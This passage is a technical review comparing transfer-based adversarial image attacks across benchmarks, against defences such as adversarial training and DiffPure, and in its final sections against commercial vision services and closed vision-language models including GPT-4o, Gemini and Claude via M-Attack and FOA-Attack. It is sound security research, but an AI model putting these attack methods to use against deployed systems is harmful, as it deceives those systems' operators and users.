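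Wang, Ge and colleagues call equal-weight averaging "suboptimal" and say methods that adjust the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Their results on the unknown transformers give little support for this. SVRE and AdaEA scored within half a point of equal-weight averaging, SMER one point more and CWA 15 points less. These differences are hard to see in the printed averages, which include the four surrogates that nearly every ensemble attack fools.

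Some ensemble attacks refine their images by querying the victim model. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) tested such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared them with baselines that sent no queries. Existing methods failed to generalise to harder settings, and the queries brought little or no benefit.

### Feature-level attacks with a stronger optimiser

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared feature-level attacks using MI-FGSM, a fairly weak optimiser. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tested whether new losses still help once the attacker also transforms the input. They used five convolutional networks, four transformers and the multilayer perceptron MLP-Mixer, with each of the ten serving as a surrogate against the other nine. Each attack ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255.

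Li and colleagues also made the test more realistic by applying each victim's normal preprocessing, which the attacker did not know. Earlier papers often fed the adversarial image straight into the victim or only resized it, whereas deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their input. For I-FGSM on ResNet-50, applying the normal preprocessing cut average success from 13.8% to 12.2%. All the models classified the 5,000 clean images correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus the victim's accuracy under attack.

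In a search over combinations of optimisers and transformations, the best one added uniform noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, applied DI's resizing, shifted the image and used PI-FGSM's momentum. Adding Admix reduced success by 1.7 points, perhaps because the altered images no longer resembled anything the surrogate had learned. The best combination reduced the victim models' average accuracy to 42.42%. Replacing its momentum with that of NI-FGSM or MI-FGSM changed this figure by at most 0.04 points, so the look-ahead that distinguishes these momentum rules makes almost no difference once an attack varies its inputs.

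The next table shows how much the feature-level losses add under plain I-FGSM and under the stronger optimiser. Success rates are in percent, averaged over all ten surrogates and each surrogate's nine victims.

| Loss | Plain I-FGSM | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 8.4 | 57.6 |
| TAP | 8.8 | 48.5 |
| ILA++ | 20.2 | 58.5 |
| FIA | 19.9 | 45.9 |
| NAA | 27.4 | 57.4 |

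The I-FGSM column tests FIA and NAA without momentum, which their own papers do not do. With ResNet-50 as the source model, FIA reached 31.5% and NAA 29.7%, compared with 12.2% for the classification loss. Importance weights therefore help a good deal without momentum, although 100 steps of I-FGSM is a weak baseline because the attack transfers much less well after the first few steps.

The advantage disappears under the stronger optimiser. NAA matches the ordinary loss, ILA++ beats it by a point and FIA loses almost 12 points. The comparison favoured the feature-level attacks, because Li and colleagues tuned the attacks' settings on 500 separate images using the same ten models. The advantage probably disappears because FIA and NAA get much of their gain from averaging over altered images, and the optimiser already provides that variety. The experiment didn't include BFA, P2FA or ILPD, so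 it doesn't show that all feature-level losses are redundant.

The averages also combine results that vary widely by surrogate. FIA trails the ordinary loss by 2.5 points on ResNet-50 but by 24 on EfficientNetV2-M. NAA gains four points on Inception-v3 and five on MLP-Mixer. TAP does badly overall but gains six points on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers.

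Choosing a better surrogate can matter more than any of these losses. With the stronger optimiser and the ordinary classification loss, average success ranged from 41.4% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate to 67.3% with ViT-B. Li and colleagues also found that SGM, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, transferred better from ViT-B to convolutional networks than from ResNet-50 to transformers. It fooled the five convolutional networks on 63% to 72% of images and the four transformers on 52% to 63%. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but performed differently as surrogates, so the way a network was trained also matters.

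### Weak baselines and unequal settings

According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, some published attacks look like improvements only because their papers left out relevant earlier attacks. In their benchmark, AI-FGTM, which adjusts the step size with a rule taken from network training, averaged 31.5% on the seven victims, less than MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM was published well after VMI-FGSM but averaged 37.7%, compared with VMI-FGSM's 54.6%.

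Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/255. They judged only about half of earlier comparisons fair. To make their own comparison fair, they ran each attack with only its core technique, grouped similar attacks and used the same settings within each group.

How input transformations rank against each other depends heavily on the number of altered copies each uses per step. VT, the sampling part of VMI-FGSM, normally uses 20 copies, while DI uses one. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, VT beat DI by 68.6% to 65.4% at these settings, but DI reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies. With five copies each and ResNet-50 as surrogate, DI averaged 76.2% on four victims and Admix 62.5%, the reverse of their order in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark. The attacks in that benchmark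 may use different numbers of copies, which probably explains the conflict.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to the greater diversity of its copies. They measured diversity by how much each transformation changed the score of the top class. DI ranked first and Admix last, both on this measure and in transfer. The measure predicts transfer less well for the methods in between. TI, which shifts the image, scored almost 20 times as high as VT on diversity, but their average transfer success was practically the same, and VT did better on Inception-v3 and ViT.

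TI's results also depend on how it is implemented. It averages 31.1% in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, below MI-FGSM without any transformation. The usual shortcut is to blur the gradient instead of shifting the image many times, but Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the image is more effective.

The number of steps affects momentum and feature-level attacks differently. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and its two look-ahead variants peaked within ten steps and could then get worse, while other kinds of attack had not yet converged. They therefore used ten steps for the momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative ones. A benchmark that runs every attack for ten steps may underestimate feature-level attacks relative to momentum attacks.

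This could partly explain why the two benchmarks report very different success rates for FIA, even though both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255.

| Attack | Benchmark | VGG | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | Wang, Ge and colleagues | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Plain iterative | Zhao and colleagues | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| MI-FGSM | Wang, Ge and colleagues | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
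| MI-FGSM | Zhao and colleagues | 78.1 | 55.8 | 31.4 |
| FIA | Wang, Ge and colleagues | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| FIA | Zhao and colleagues | 97.1 | 88.4 | 61.8 |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FIA beat MI-FGSM by an average of 23 points over four victim models, compared with five points over the seven in the newer benchmark. Zhao and colleagues gave FIA five times as many steps and chose its layer by testing transfer. These choices can't explain the higher rates of MI-FGSM, which ran for ten steps in both sets of tests.

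The remaining differences include the images, the VGG version (VGG-19 or VGG-16) and perhaps the surrogate's weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer public ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with label smoothing showed that two networks with the same name can make very different surrogates. The size of the gap therefore depends on the weights and settings, and so does the amount that momentum removes, which was 18% in one benchmark.

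How well trained generators rank against other attacks depends strongly on the victim models. A generator is a separate network trained to produce a perturbation for any image in one pass. Zhao and colleagues found such attacks the strongest overall, but in TA-Bench the iterative optimiser beat all of them. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, GAPF, a generator with a feature-level loss, averaged 47.1%, compared with 68.9% for the optimiser. GAPF fooled VGG-19 on 93.8% of images but ViT-B on only 14.2%, so a test confined to older convolutional networks would have ranked it much higher. TA-Bench's budget was also half that used by Zhao and colleagues.

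### Gains at equal cost

Many of the larger gains come from attacks that compute many more gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that papers report this computation, but they do not list it for the attacks in their benchmark. The next table shows their success rates alongside the number of gradients each attack computes per image when run for ten steps with its usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Mean of seven victims (%) |
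|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 34.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 37.6 |
| GI-FGSM | 15 | 44.2 |
| FIA | 40 | 39.4 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 58.3 |
| MEF | 200 | 86.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 54.6 |
| PGN | 400 | 75.7 |

Momentum adds 15 points without extra gradients, and GI-FGSM adds another ten with five. VMI-FGSM needs nearly 200 more gradients to add the next ten. Computation alone does not determine the ranking. MEF beats VMI-FGSM by 32 points with almost the same computation, and beats PGN by 11 points with half of PGN's computation.

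An attacker also cannot get these gains by running I-FGSM or MI-FGSM for longer, because extra steps soon stop helping. Extra gradients help when they come from different inputs. TA-Bench's stronger optimiser uses only one altered copy per step, so it and plain I-FGSM both compute 100 gradients. The optimiser's average success rate is 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. This somewhat overstates the optimiser's advantage, since 100 steps are far too many for I-FGSM.

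Li and colleagues then tested whether some compute-heavy attacks succeed because of the mechanisms they are named after. They compared VT, IR and TAIG with simple baselines that made the same kind of random changes to the input and ran the same number of backward passes. The baseline for VT, for example, averaged the gradients of noisy copies without the correction for variance. Each baseline transferred better than the attack it was matched to. Li and colleagues conclude that input changes and averaging may be the most effective part of these methods. None of the benchmarks ran this test on MEF, PGN, BFA or OPS.

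The amount of compute an attack uses matters less for assessing security than for judging the ideas behind it. Even PGN's 400 gradients take little compute for someone who needs one adversarial image, and all the work runs on the attacker's own machine. Attacks that use more compute are therefore the right guide to what an outsider can do, while comparisons at equal compute show which part of the method produces the improvement.

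### Visibility at the same budget

Perturbations with the same ε can differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues compared the altered images using the widely used measures PSNR, LPIPS and FID, among others. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) reflects the average squared change to the pixels, and a higher value means a smaller change. LPIPS compares the images in the feature space of a neural network. Lower values are better for both LPIPS and FID, which Tao, Long and colleagues also used. The table also gives each attack's average success on DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ViT, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and ε = 16/255.

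| Attack | Mean success (%) | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3 | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8 | 24.9 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| VT | 72.7 | 27.3 | 0.200 | 51.9 |
| DI | 76.2 | 28.0 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| NAA | 83.0 | 26.6 | 0.207 | 109.4 |
| FIA | 86.2 | 26.5 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| CDA (generator) | 94.6 | 24.2 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

Of the iterative attacks here, the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, changes pixels the most. Its PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 14.6 brightness levels, compared with 10.0 for PGD and 12.0 for FIA. MI-FGSM gains eight points over PGD with a perturbation almost 50% larger, while FIA gains 32 points with one about 20% larger. Holding the root-mean-square change constant instead of ε would probably favour FIA more clearly.

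A large gain does not require a larger perturbation. DI beat PGD by 22 points with nearly the same PSNR and LPIPS, though it computed five times as many gradients. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer and stealth tend to conflict, and most of the attacks fit this pattern. DI's FID is twice PGD's, but FID partly reflects how well an attack disrupts networks, so it is weaker evidence that a person would notice the perturbation.

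Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students familiar with adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of altered images, all based on ten photographs. The students rated the images from generators lowest in quality. A small classifier trained on 400 images from each of 24 attacks correctly identified the attack behind a new image 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. An operator who expects a known attack might therefore recognise its images without knowing which surrogate the attacker used.

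## Defended victims and targeted attacks

With perturbations limited to 16/255, the strongest attack in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark has a gap of only three points between known and unknown models when the classifiers are undefended. Attacks succeed much less often against defended models, and less often still when they must produce a specific wrong label.

### Adversarially trained victims

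Dong and colleagues attacked three networks that had gone through ensemble adversarial training. With a single ordinary surrogate and ε = 16, MI-FGSM fooled them on 7.8% to 26.1% of images, and I-FGSM on 4.1% to 9.3%. Dong and colleagues then held out one of the three and ran the attack for 20 steps on the averaged logits of six surrogates: the four ordinary networks and the two remaining adversarially trained ones.

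| Held-out victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM on the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 | 99.6 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 | 99.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 99.7 |

Momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate against all three victims, but the gap in success rate between the surrogate and the victims was still 59 to 76 points. The victims had classified every image correctly before the attack, so the attack caused all of their errors.

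Some of the six surrogates were closely related to the victim, which probably helped. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, where all the surrogates were ordinary networks, using four surrogates instead of one raised MI-FGSM's success rate on an adversarially trained victim only from 40.6% to 43.4%.

### Correcting for errors on clean images

Most of that 40.6% is ordinary error, although the figure looks as good as Dong and colleagues' best result. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, and adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying clean photographs. Their paper doesn't give the clean error for this victim, but we can estimate it from the weakest attacks. I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and several other weak attacks score between 39% and 40%. The lowest rate in the benchmark is 38.4%, from a generator called ADA, so the clean error is probably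 about 38%.

Let r be the reported rate and c the clean error. If the images that the victim gets wrong without an attack stay wrong, the attack fools this share of the images that the victim had right:

(r − c) / (1 − c)

The table applies the formula with c = 38.4%. All values are in percent. DRA, in the last row, fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients better match the distribution of the data.

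| Attack | Reported rate | Estimated share of correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 4 |
| FIA | 41.1 | 4 |
| BFA | 44.6 | 10 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 15 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 17 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 37 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 53 |

The small estimates are uncertain. If the clean error were 36%, the estimate would rise from 2% to 6% for I-FGSM and from 15% to 18% for MEF, but the ranking would not change. In the reported rates, BFA leads MI-FGSM by four points, compared with 46 points on undefended victims.

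Zhao and colleagues did measure clean error, on a different adversarially trained model, and their results support the correction. Their victim misclassified 22.2% of the clean images. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, its error was 22.1% under PGD, 22.6% under MI-FGSM and 25.1% under FIA. MI-FGSM raised the error 0.4 points above the clean rate, and FIA raised it 2.9 points. Under PGD, the error was slightly below the clean rate, so a weak attack can correct as many mistakes as it causes.

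The protection depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a model trained against perturbations with a limited L2 norm. Its error was 23.0% on clean images and 61.2% under PGD, which limits the change to each pixel value. Dong and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch in the other direction. They gave a one-step attack's perturbation the same L2 norm as FGSM's but did not limit the change to individual pixel values, and success on the held-out ens3 network rose from 15.4% to 35.4%.

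### Comparison with white-box attacks

At 4/255, the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s discussed earlier had victim-based gaps of 32 and 42 points. Transfer attacks achieved at most 4% of the white-box success rate on either model.

Neither benchmark reports W, the white-box success rate, for its defended victims at 16/255, but W must lie between the highest transfer rate on that victim and 100%. The lower limit holds because an attacker who has the weights can also run any transfer attack. The next table uses these limits and Wang, Ge and colleagues' results to give a range for each victim-based gap, in percentage points. Clean error cancels out because both W and T include it. HGD and NRP are trained networks that clean the image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. DiffPure does the same with a diffusion model.

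| Victim | Best transfer rate (%) | Gap, MI-FGSM | Gap, BFA | Gap, MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.8 | 30–59 | 26–55 | 23–52 |
| Randomized smoothing | 85.7 | 58–73 | 53–67 | 45–59 |
| DiffPure | 88.9 | 76–87 | 63–74 | 45–56 |
| HGD | 98.1 | 80–82 | 20–22 | 11–13 |
| NRP | 96.0 | 38–42 | 16–20 | 14–18 |

For the adversarially trained victim, the true gap is probably near the top of its range, because white-box attacks fooled about a third or more of the images on comparable models even at a quarter of this budget.

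The difference in gap between two attacks does not depend on W. On the adversarially trained victim, the gap is 0.9 points smaller with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM, 4.9 points smaller with BFA and 7.9 points smaller with MEF. On the seven undefended victims, the corresponding reductions are 15, 61 and 67 points. The later attacks do nearly as well against HGD as against an undefended network.

### Purification and DiffPure

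DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM succeeds against it on 8.7% of images, MI-FGSM on 13.3%, BFA on 26.0%, MEF on 44.3% and OPS on 88.9%. Misclassification of unperturbed images can account for at most a small part of the higher rates, since the weakest attacks succeed on just over 8% of images.

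Zhao and colleagues found that transfer attacks broke DiffPure, and concluded that it gives a "false sense of security" because its inventors had claimed better white-box robustness than adversarial training. In their tests, the clean error was 8.3%. MI-FGSM raised it to 21.4% and FIA to 28.5%, but CDA, which uses a generator, raised it to 62.0%, and RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, to 69.4%.

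They attribute the difference to the coarseness of the perturbation. DiffPure's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it hides fine patterns but averages out over larger areas. Over a block of 16 × 16 pixels, for example, the average noise is one sixteenth as large as the noise on a single pixel, so a faint shift of the whole block stands out and the diffusion model is likely to keep it. Generators produce such coarse patterns. NRP, whose training included them, has the opposite weakness. CDA scored 3.9% against NRP, while the momentum attack that looks ahead by one gradient scored 93.3%.

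CDA's success rate against NRP is below NRP's clean error of 9.8%, so subtracting clean error would give a negative result. The correction therefore works only where an attack leaves the victim's existing mistakes in place.

The results from Wang, Ge and colleagues support the explanation. PIM, which spreads its noise over patches, is only about four points better than MI-FGSM on undefended victims, but it scores 38.3% against DiffPure, nearly three times MI-FGSM's rate. TI does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on undefended victims but scores 32.3% against DiffPure. Their version of TI blurs the gradient, which makes the perturbation coarser. Zhao and colleagues' version, which shifts the image instead, scored only 16.1%.

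The two papers therefore agree that DiffPure stops most of the fine noise that ordinary momentum attacks produce, but fails against coarse perturbations and some of the newest attacks. Anyone judging its security should go by the strongest attack, and by that standard Zhao and colleagues' warning holds at a budget of 16/255. That doesn't refute a claim of white-box robustness at a smaller budget, such as 4/255.

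The size of the effect is less certain. CDA scored 62.0% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 32.5% in the newer benchmark. The difference is larger for HGD, where MI-FGSM scored 87.5% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 17.9% in the newer benchmark. One likely reason is that several of Zhao and colleagues' defences protected the surrogate network. PGD still succeeded on every image after two simple preprocessing steps, although it fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 on only 79.6% of images. If the classifier behind DiffPure was also the surrogate, the attacker knew part of the victim, and the rates overstate transfer to an unknown model.

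### Choosing a surrogate for a defended victim

The attacks that work best against adversarially trained models change the surrogate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, RFA raised the adversarially trained victim's error from 22.2% to 62.0%, so the victim misclassified about half of the images it had originally classified correctly. None of the attacks from ordinary surrogates raised the error above 26.0%. RFA's surrogate had been adversarially trained with twice this victim's perturbation budget, which may have made it a particularly good match. On an undefended DenseNet-121, however, RFA scored 77.7%, slightly less than plain PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50.

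DRA is more versatile. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, it has the highest success rate against the adversarially trained victim and against randomized smoothing, and it averages 88% on the seven undefended victims. An attacker who does not know whether the victim has a defence could also combine ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, as Dong and colleagues did.

PubDef is a defence built specifically against transfer attacks, using a model trained on adversarial examples from 24 public networks. The model misclassifies only 4.6% of clean images, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests MI-FGSM fooled it on 60.8% of images and FIA on 92.6%. Those tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the one in PubDef's own evaluation, so they show that the protection does not extend to larger perturbations.

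Existing ensemble attacks failed to generalise to the harder settings in TransferBench, which also included robust victims. Brau and co-authors argue that earlier evaluations were biased because they left out such victims and ignored the choice of surrogates. An ensemble attack's high success rate on ordinary networks is therefore poor evidence of how well it would work on a defended one.

### Why targeted attacks need more agreement

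Let z_j be the victim's logit for class j. An untargeted attack succeeds if at least one wrong class overtakes the correct class y:

z_j(x\*) > z_y(x\*) for some j ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class t beats every other class:

z_t(x\*) > z_j(x\*) for all j ≠ t

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the untargeted attack has 999 ways to succeed. The targeted attack has to satisfy 999 inequalities at once.

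Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat" on both the surrogate and the victim, and the attacker wants the victim to classify it as "cat". On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers "dog" by 3 and raises "cat" by 5. The logits become 3, 4 and 6, and the attack succeeds. On the victim, the perturbation also lowers "dog" by 3 but raises "cat" by only 2. The logits become 3, 4 and 3, so the victim classifies the image as "wolf". The perturbation transfers as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

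According to Zhao and colleagues, untargeted and targeted attacks depend on different mechanisms. An untargeted attack exploits the victim's sensitivity to small changes, and perturbations in many directions work, including some random ones. A targeted attack succeeds only if the perturbation represents the target class in a form that the victim recognises.

Momentum does little to improve targeted transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3% targeted transfer regardless of the number of steps, while the version that looks ahead by only the last gradient reached 9.4%. Dong and colleagues got higher rates, but they used six surrogates and a budget of ε = 48, three times the usual budget. With that setup, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on at least 99.5% of images on the surrogates, 11.4% to 17.6% on ordinary held-out networks, and 0.2% to 0.9% on adversarially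 trained held-out networks.

In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble attack succeeded far less often when it was targeted. MI-FGSM on four convolutional surrogates fooled the four transformers on 54.4% of images when any wrong label counted. When it had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on 0.6%, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

### Feature-level attacks with a chosen label

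BFA, the strongest untargeted feature-level attack in the benchmark, is poorly suited to targeted attacks. It reaches only 24.8% on its own ResNet-50 surrogate and at most 5.8% on any victim. Its main problem arises before transfer, since it usually fails to produce the target label even on the surrogate, whose gradients it uses. BFA was built to suppress the features that support the correct class, and suppressing them does not create evidence for the target class.

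Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) is a targeted feature-level attack. At random points during the attack, it mixes the adversarial image's feature maps with those of unrelated clean images, after certain convolutional layers and all fully connected layers. The clean images' features interfere with the target class, so the attack has to find a perturbation that produces the target label anyway. A perturbation that works only in one precise state of the surrogate tends to fail under this mixing.

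The next table compares the success rates, in percent, of CFM and other attacks from ResNet-50 at 16/255. Logit maximises the target class's logit. FFT starts from a finished adversarial image and strengthens the target's features in a middle layer. Everywhere attacks many small regions of the image together, so that the target class appears in whichever regions the victim model uses.

| Attack | Surrogate | Mean of seven undefended victims | HGD | Adversarial training | Smoothing | DiffPure |
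|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 14.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| BFA | 24.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.7 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 39.1 |

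BFA's surrogate-based gap is 21 points and CFM's is 52, although CFM transfers almost 13 times as often. Other attacks reach the chosen label on ResNet-50 for every image, so the gap can also be measured from 100%. On the undefended victims, that gap is 96 points for BFA, 52 for CFM and 22 for L2T.

Only the results for CFM support the "clear hierarchy" that Wang, Ge and colleagues see, in which attacks on intermediate features beat attacks on the logits. FFT, BFA and ILPD all transfer less well than Logit, even though Logit succeeds on just 57.2% of images on the surrogate. L2T was not designed for targeted attacks, but on all seven undefended victims it does better than Everywhere, which the paper names as the best input transformation for such attacks. As with untargeted attacks, varying the input seems to help more than changing the loss.

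### Chosen labels on defended victims

A victim's errors on clean images hardly affect targeted success rates, because they rarely match the chosen label. A rate near zero therefore means that the attack almost always fails. CFM produces the chosen label on 54.2% of images against HGD but on fewer than 1% against adversarial training, smoothing, DiffPure and NRP. L2T succeeds on 77.6% of images against undefended victims and on 0.2% against the adversarially trained one.

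A plausible reason is that a perturbation computed on a normally trained surrogate represents the target class largely through fragile patterns, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. An untargeted attack can still succeed by damaging the features that the robust victim uses, but a targeted attack has to make those features convincingly resemble the target class.

OPS is an exception because it succeeds more often against two defended victims than against undefended ones. It reaches the chosen label on 45.2% of images against adversarial training and 39.1% against DiffPure, but on only 23.7% across undefended victims. No other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.3% on the adversarially trained victim. Over 300 steps, OPS's varied transformations and noise may build large, stable features of the target class, which robust networks respond to more than ordinary ones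 do. Wang, Ge and colleagues offer no explanation, and a result this unusual needs replication.

Neither benchmark ran a white-box targeted attack on its defended victims, so the victim-based gap for those models is unknown. Adversarial training may make it hard even for an attacker with the weights to force a chosen label, in which case the attacker's lack of access would explain only part of these failures.

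## Commercial services and vision-language models

The victims so far were models that researchers could download, and most were trained on the same images as the surrogate. An attacker who targets a commercial service does not know its architecture, its training data, or how it resizes, crops or compresses uploaded images. The weights are also private, so studies of these services can report how often attacks transfer, but not the victim-based gap.

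### Image-recognition services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues attacked four image-labelling services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes and combined different networks, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. They used each setting to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial examples.

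Judging whether an attack succeeded was harder than in the laboratory because a service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", each with a confidence score. Mao and colleagues matched each service's labels to ImageNet classes by hand. They ignored labels with low confidence and counted an image as misclassified if none of the remaining labels matched its class. They also recorded how often a service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

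The table shows both rates in percent, averaged over the settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column gives the misclassification rate for random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Same wrong label as surrogate | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first because a service may return both the right and the wrong label. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these rates because the rates depend on the hand-made lists.

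They made the random noise by moving every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the full range, and redrew it until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times. The noise used no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on all four services. The comparison is unfair to attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. But the noise also beat many attacks with the same limit per pixel value, so much of those attacks' success may come from degrading the image instead of exploiting weaknesses the services share with the surrogate. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate correlated more strongly with the perturbation's L2 norm (above 0.8) than with its largest change to any pixel value (at most 0.41). Perturbation size therefore matters on commercial services, just as Chen and colleagues found it does in the laboratory.

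Some laboratory findings did not hold for commercial services. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but ResNets of three depths did equally well on object recognition, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about eight points. Earlier work had also found VGG to be the best family of surrogates, but Mao and colleagues found no best family. Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet made it more accurate but lowered the misclassification rate by about two points.

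The advantage of single-step attacks did carry over. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than PGD's with ResNet surrogates and 15 points higher with VGG surrogates. Momentum was meant to correct this weakness of iterative attacks. None of the nine algorithms used momentum or a feature-level loss, so the study doesn't show whether either would have helped.

### Matching embeddings instead of labels

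A vision-language model answers, in ordinary text, questions about an image. It usually has a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a language model, which processes these vectors together with the user's question. Many open models take their encoder from CLIP, a system trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings (vectors).

These models have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker has no class score to raise. The attacker instead chooses a target image and moves the photograph's embedding towards the target's:

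maximise Σₖ cos(hₖ(x\*), hₖ(x_target)) within the budget

Here hₖ is the k-th open encoder used as a surrogate. Attacks such as NRDM and FIA push features in a middle layer away from their clean values. Embedding attacks instead pull the encoder's final features towards a chosen meaning. The target can be an image or a text, since CLIP places both in the same space, but image targets transferred better in tests of AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind.

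An attack succeeds if the victim model describes the target instead of the photograph. This is a targeted attack, but it is easier than one on ImageNet because any description of roughly the right subject counts.

### M-Attack

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) began by examining why earlier embedding attacks failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations had little visible structure, and 6% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack and the model, produced vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract" that didn't identify the target.

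M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders and computes each gradient on a random crop of the image, enlarged to full size. Every crop has to resemble the target by itself, so the attack must spread the target's features over many parts of the picture. The targeted Everywhere attack on classifiers relies on much the same idea.

Li, Zhao and colleagues used M-Attack to alter 100 photographs at ε = 16/255 and showed them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model described the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.3 counted as successes. The attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. At ε = 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

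The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, because the judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but otherwise differ. A second measure used keywords that people had written for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of images, but every keyword for only 13%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack on 1,000 images and reported success rates at several thresholds. The next table compares these rates, in percent, with those from a rerun in the paper that introduced FOA-Attack, a later method. The rerun used a threshold of 0.5.

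| Victim | M-Attack, 0.3 | M-Attack, 0.5 | M-Attack, 0.5 (rerun) | FOA-Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 76.3 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The rerun, which shares no authors with the original, agrees with it to within about a point on all three models, so the effect is real. But the "over 90%" in the title of Li, Zhao and colleagues' paper holds only for OpenAI's models and only at the lenient threshold.

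### FOA-Attack

A vision transformer produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. M-Attack matches only the whole-image vectors. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which also matches the patch vectors because they carry more detail. It groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters, then pairs the clusters of the two images by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the least total distance, weighted by the amount moved.

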